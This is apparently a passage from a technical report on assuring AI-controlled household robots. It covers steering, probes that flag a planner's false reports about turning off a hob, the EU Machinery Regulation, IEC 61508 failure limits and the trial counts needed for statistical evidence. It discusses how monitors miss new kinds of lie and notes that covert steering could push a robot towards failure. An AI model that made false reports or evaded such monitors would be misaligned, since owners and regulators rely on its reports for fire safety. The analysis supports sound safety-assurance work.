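When the task was to keep the arm above or below a certain height, steering worked, but so did clipping the commanded movements, with a margin of only 4 cm in one case. Steering was more useful for choices that a limit on movement can't describe. The table shows how often a real arm made the preferred choice in 50 attempts.

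| Preferred choice, from Buurmeijer and colleagues | No steering | Changed instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coffee mug's handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| A banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| A glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Even 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, which is too high if a failure means putting a fork in a blender. The blender and oven tests also ended once the arm picked something up. Buurmeijer and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety and could complement filters on the robot's output.

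Wording the instruction more carefully isn't a dependable alternative. When Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 79% of 120 attempts, about as often as it completed tasks it was asked to do. They recommend enforcing prohibitions by some means other than the instruction.

A robot could use a camera to check what it is holding before it approaches the blender. That check would probably involve another neural network, but it would still work if the steering failed. Steering could then reduce how often the check stops the robot, like the middle layer that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The maker could support this claim by counting the stops in 1,000 tasks with steering and 1,000 without.

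Steering might also help the robot complete its task. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 15 attempts per task to find activation patterns typical of success but not of failure, then partly filtered out everything else while the model ran. This raised the average success rate by about 40 percentage points on three real tasks, including opening a drawer, with 15 trials of each. If it worked as well on hob knobs, the robot would leave fewer burners on, and the maker could show this by testing the steered robot with a power meter.

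Miao and colleagues warn that the same technique could steer a robot towards failure, and that a steered robot's movements are hard to distinguish from an unsteered one's. They recommend recording the steering as part of the robot's specification and monitoring its output separately. Without such a record, someone investigating a kitchen fire might not know whether steering was on.

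## What machinery law and safety standards would require

From 20 January 2027, robot makers that sell in Europe will have to comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). A probe that people's safety depends on would probably count as a safety function under this law, and an outside body might have to assess it before the robot goes on sale. Even at their most lenient level, the standards engineers use for such functions require fewer than one failure in ten, and published probes often miss more than a tenth of what they are meant to detect. A maker that rents its planner over the internet can't use a probe at all, because it can't read the planner's activations.

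### Whether the law covers the robot and its probe

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner probably is one, but a humanoid that cooks and carries laundry is harder to classify. The exclusion depends on intended use, so the law would cover the hob robot if its maker also sold it to restaurants or care homes. This section assumes that the maker does.

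The maker then has to assess the risks and deal with them in a fixed order: design hazards out where it can, protect people from the hazards that remain, then warn users about what is left. For the hob, a design that removes the danger takes priority over any monitor. The maker can't rebuild its customers' hobs, but it could limit the robot's intended use to hobs with their own cut-off.

The law requires technical documentation that covers much of what a safety case would: the risk assessment, protective measures, remaining risks and test results. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the documentation should also describe the system's capabilities and limitations and how the maker tested it. Unlike a safety case, it doesn't have to include an argument linking the evidence to a claim, so a maker could report a probe's AUROC without explaining why that result applies to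 a robot in a kitchen.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that is meant to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A probe that cuts off the gas fits this definition, but one that engineers use only to search trial reports before release doesn't. If the probe only sends the robot back for another look, whether it qualifies may depend on the risk assessment. A maker that relies on the probe to reduce the risk can hardly argue that it isn't a safety function.

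A probe sold separately would be a "safety component", a term that explicitly includes software, while one built in by the robot maker would be part of an embedded system. If either the component or the system uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these are two of only six product categories for which such assessment is compulsory. The maker can have the outside body examine a representative design, approve its whole quality system or check each robot individually. For an embedded system, the requirement covers only that system, not the rest of the robot. A built-in cut-off that follows a fixed rule about a power reading wouldn't trigger this requirement, so makers have another reason to prefer the meter.

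### Whether a frozen probe is "self-evolving"

As Cristal Standards (2025) points out, the law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. The phrase could cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or also models that learned during training and then stayed fixed. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that a system's capability matters as well as when it learns. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, because it would bring many more products under outside assessment.

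The law's wording gives some support to the narrower reading. It requires makers to consider hazards that may arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen probe doesn't evolve. The drafting history is ambiguous. *The interplay between the new machinery regulation and artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) describes a proposed amendment that would have covered only AI able to evolve during regular operation. The final text omits that limit. Lawmakers may have rejected it or thought that "self-evolving" already expressed it.

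On the narrower reading, the maker could assess a frozen probe itself but would need an outside body to assess one that adapts in the customer's home. Suppose a probe raises its threshold each time the owner dismisses an alarm. After a few dismissals, the threshold might rise from 0.7 to 0.9, and a false report that scores 0.82 would no longer trigger an alarm. This design might be illegal even with an outside assessment, because the law forbids changes to settings, by the machine or its operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation.

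A probe that the maker refits in its laboratory after each planner update is harder to classify. Engineers make the changes, so the probe isn't obviously evolving by itself. But freezing the probe wouldn't keep the monitor's behaviour constant, because a new planner can change its scores. For safety, whether the probe evolves by itself matters less than whether the maker has tested the current probe and planner together.

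An outside body would also have little to check the probe against. A machine that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no such machinery standards for AI are available yet, although the legal requirements apply in full. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The state of science presumably includes published findings that probes fail on new kinds of lie.

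In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems won't apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act. A robot that goes on sale in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the general safety requirements well before the detailed ones for AI apply.

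### When an update counts as a substantial modification

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) observed that people commonly modify machines after sale, sometimes without the manufacturer's agreement, and that the old law didn't address this. It also listed the effect of software updates on a machine's behaviour as a concern.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

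- the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- it makes extra protection necessary, either new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Private owners who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

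An update that the robot's maker planned is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it replaces the entire planner. The maker still has to correct or recall robots that no longer meet the requirements.

The case is less clear when the planner's supplier updates it without notice. Suppose the new version shifts the activations and the probe now misses most false reports. The maker didn't plan this, and the risk has gone up. But if refitting the old probe is enough, the robot needs no new protective device, and the update may not meet the third condition. If the maker has to add a power meter and connect it to the cut-off, the update probably does meet it. A literal reading of the law could then make the model's supplier responsible as a manufacturer.

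A change can thus invalidate the evidence for a probe even if the law doesn't count it as a substantial modification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, applies a stricter principle, that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change. In its safety case, the maker should therefore treat any change to the planner, its standing instructions or the camera as a reason to repeat the trials.

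### The failure rates that standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It sets a failure probability for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and a failure rate for continuous ones, such as collision avoidance (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*). The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

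| Level in IEC 61508 | Failures allowed when the function is rarely needed | Dangerous failures allowed when it is often or always needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 demands | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

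PRISM, the probe that screens instructions for a planner, missed about 20% of physical dangers in its original test and 31% of dangerous instructions in a harder one. These rates are about two to three times the 10% limit for SIL 1. That limit covers the whole safety function, including the computer that runs the probe and the valve that shuts off the gas. If the other parts fail in 4% of cases, the probe can miss at most about 6%.

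The middle column applies only when the function is needed no more than once a year. At the invented rate of one false report in 400 attempts, a robot that turns off one burner a day makes about 0.9 false reports a year, so an honesty monitor would just qualify. With two burners a day, it makes about 1.8, and the hourly limit applies. SIL 1 then allows about 0.088 failures a year, so the monitor would have to miss fewer than 5% of false reports. Using the robot more would therefore make the requirement stricter, even if the probe and the planner stayed the same.

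These limits apply only to dangerous failures. A probe that raised an alarm on every report would never miss a case that needed one, so it would meet even the SIL 4 limit. The maker would have to justify the probe's false alarm rate separately.

Machine builders often use another standard, ISO 13849, which has five performance levels from "a" to "e", expressed as dangerous failures per hour. Level d, like SIL 2, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. A probe that missed even one false report a year would be far from level d. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, uses these levels. Its 2011 edition required level d by default for the safety-related parts of a robot's control system, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions. Household robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.

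Even a probe that missed fewer than one in ten cases wouldn't automatically reach SIL 1, because existing standards set no numerical targets for software, according to Kläs and colleagues. Hardware wears out at random, but software in the same state gives the same output for the same input, so its failures are systematic. Standards therefore tell developers how to find and prevent software errors. Kläs and colleagues still recommend numerical targets for learned components, because many errors will remain and testers can estimate how often normal use will trigger them.

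The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The ISO and IEC technical report on functional safety and AI is more permissive, though not binding. It allows developers to use AI in a safety function if they can identify suitable methods for showing that it works. It offers no set of requirements that a maker could meet for kinds of AI where no adequate methods are known. It also suggests having a supervision function keep the system within safe limits, which a conventional gas cut-off could do.

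A probe could still be useful below SIL 1. Kläs and colleagues describe a safety warning for a risk so low that people have always accepted it. Even a warning that often fails may be better than none. They would justify it by showing that its developers had removed errors as far as reasonably practicable, and they would set a much weaker target than SIL 1. A probe that catches 80% of the remaining false reports could be justified this way if the hob's own cut-off already made the risk acceptable.

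### How many trials a claim needs

The 29 catches in a row that support a detection rate of 90% come from a general formula. A probe that misses a share p of false reports catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and 95% confidence requires that probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a monitor has no misses in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. It takes 29 trials without a miss to establish a rate below one in ten, and 2,995 to establish a rate below one in a thousand. If the monitor misses once, those numbers rise to 46 and about 4,740.

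A good probe can easily fail the shorter test. A probe that misses 5% of false reports is well within the limit of one in ten, but has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The maker should therefore plan for more trials and decide in advance how many misses to accept.

Suppose the maker runs 20 test kitchens day and night, each making ten attempts an hour. If one attempt in 400 produces a false report, collecting 29 false reports would take between two and three days, and collecting 2,995 would take 250 days.

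The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thousands of false reports from 20 kitchens may not be independent, because a probe that works in a kitchen once will probably work there again. If success depends entirely on the kitchen, the maker has only 20 independent trials. Even if the probe caught every false report, the maker could conclude only that it works in at least 86% of such kitchens, which isn't enough for SIL 1.

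Trials must also represent actual use. In the example that Kläs and colleagues use, a car has to recognize stop signs on German roads, and the test needs a representative sample of German stop signs with correct labels. They allow for inputs from outside the tested conditions, such as signs across the French border, by counting every one of them as a failure:

miss rate ≤ p × (1 − q) + q,

where p is the upper limit from testing and q is the share of inputs from outside.

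This formula shows why staged lies are poor evidence. Suppose the probe catches all of 3,000 lies that engineers told the planner to tell, which puts p at about 0.001. If 70% of real false reports are perception mistakes, the test doesn't cover them, and the formula gives 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.7, or about 0.70. After 3,000 perfect trials, the maker could claim only that the probe misses no more than 70% of false reports. Even that claim assumes the other 30% resemble the staged lies, and researchers disagree about whether staged lies are really lies.

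The same formula limits the stricter claim of a miss rate of one in 1,000. If just two false reports in 1,000 come from kitchens outside the operating domain, no amount of testing inside that domain can support the claim. The robot would have to recognize those kitchens and refuse the task.

### What British regulators expect

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a workshop held in Manchester in September 2024, where six British regulatory and assurance bodies described the evidence they want for autonomous robots. The bodies were responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. The summary does not identify which body gave which answer, and it gives no required failure rates. The workshop concerned inspection robots, not household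 ones.

One expectation is that tests show the AI and the safety system are independent. A probe reads the planner's own activations, so a maker that presented a probe as the safety system would have serious difficulty passing such a test. One of the workshop's examples is a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material. It has a separate software agent that checks safety rules and takes corrective action. The robot's developers use formal methods to verify that agent, and a robot maker could verify a virtual cage in much the same way.

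Other expectations would be easier to meet. The bodies want the safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover failures as well as normal operation. They want evidence from simulation, physical tests and trials in restricted settings before wider use. They also want proof that people can intervene when necessary. For the hob, the maker could measure how often owners who receive a warning return in time to turn off the burner, since an owner who is on a plane when the alarm arrives can't intervene.

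The bodies also asked for documentation of how the robot makes decisions. Probes might help, for instance by showing engineers that the planner had registered the flame in most of the false reports they examined. But the participants who discussed the nuclear robot wanted hardware to compensate for software errors, and an explanation of the planner's decisions doesn't replace such hardware.

### What a model supplier would have to provide

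All of this assumes the maker can run the probe. If the planner is a closed model on another company's servers, the maker usually doesn't receive its activations. The maker would then have to give the transcript to a smaller open model and probe that model instead, as in *AgentDecept*.

The supplier could return the activations with each report, but it may refuse because activations could help competitors study or copy the model. Alternatively, the supplier could run the maker's probe on its own servers and return only the score. Google already runs probes inside Gemini, so this is technically feasible. The maker would still need a probe and a threshold for its own robot.

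| What the supplier would have to provide | Why the robot maker needs it |
|---|---|
| Activations from an agreed layer, or scores from the maker's probe | To run the monitor |
| A version label with every response | To know whether the planner is the one it tested |
| Notice of changes to the weights, numerical precision or hidden instructions | Each can shift the activations |
| Early access to the new version | To refit the probe and repeat the trials |
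| The old version until the trials are finished | To avoid relying on an untested monitor |
| Access for outside assessors and the authorities | To let them check the evidence |

The law already requires some of this information from the maker. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely. Versions of safety software uploaded after sale must stay on record for five years. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, which would include the probe's scores, must be kept for one year. Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The maker can hand over the probe, but it can't hand over the planner if it doesn't have it.

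Repeating the trials after every update could be the largest burden. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, warn that evidence can go out of date when a system changes and nobody reruns the verification. Their method therefore uses software to check a model of the robot's control program against its requirements and add the results to the assurance case. The maker could automate this check for the rule that the robot must look at the burner again before it reports. A probe has no such proof to rerun, so the maker would need new trials.

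If the supplier releases a new model every three months, the 250 days of testing for a miss rate of one in a thousand would not finish before the next release. Testing for a miss rate of one in ten would take two or three days, which would be manageable if the kitchens were representative. A maker that wants the stricter claim could run an open-weight planner on its own computers and keep the same version for years. It would then have full access to the activations and control over updates, but its robots would not get the improvements in newer planners, including any that made false reports rarer.
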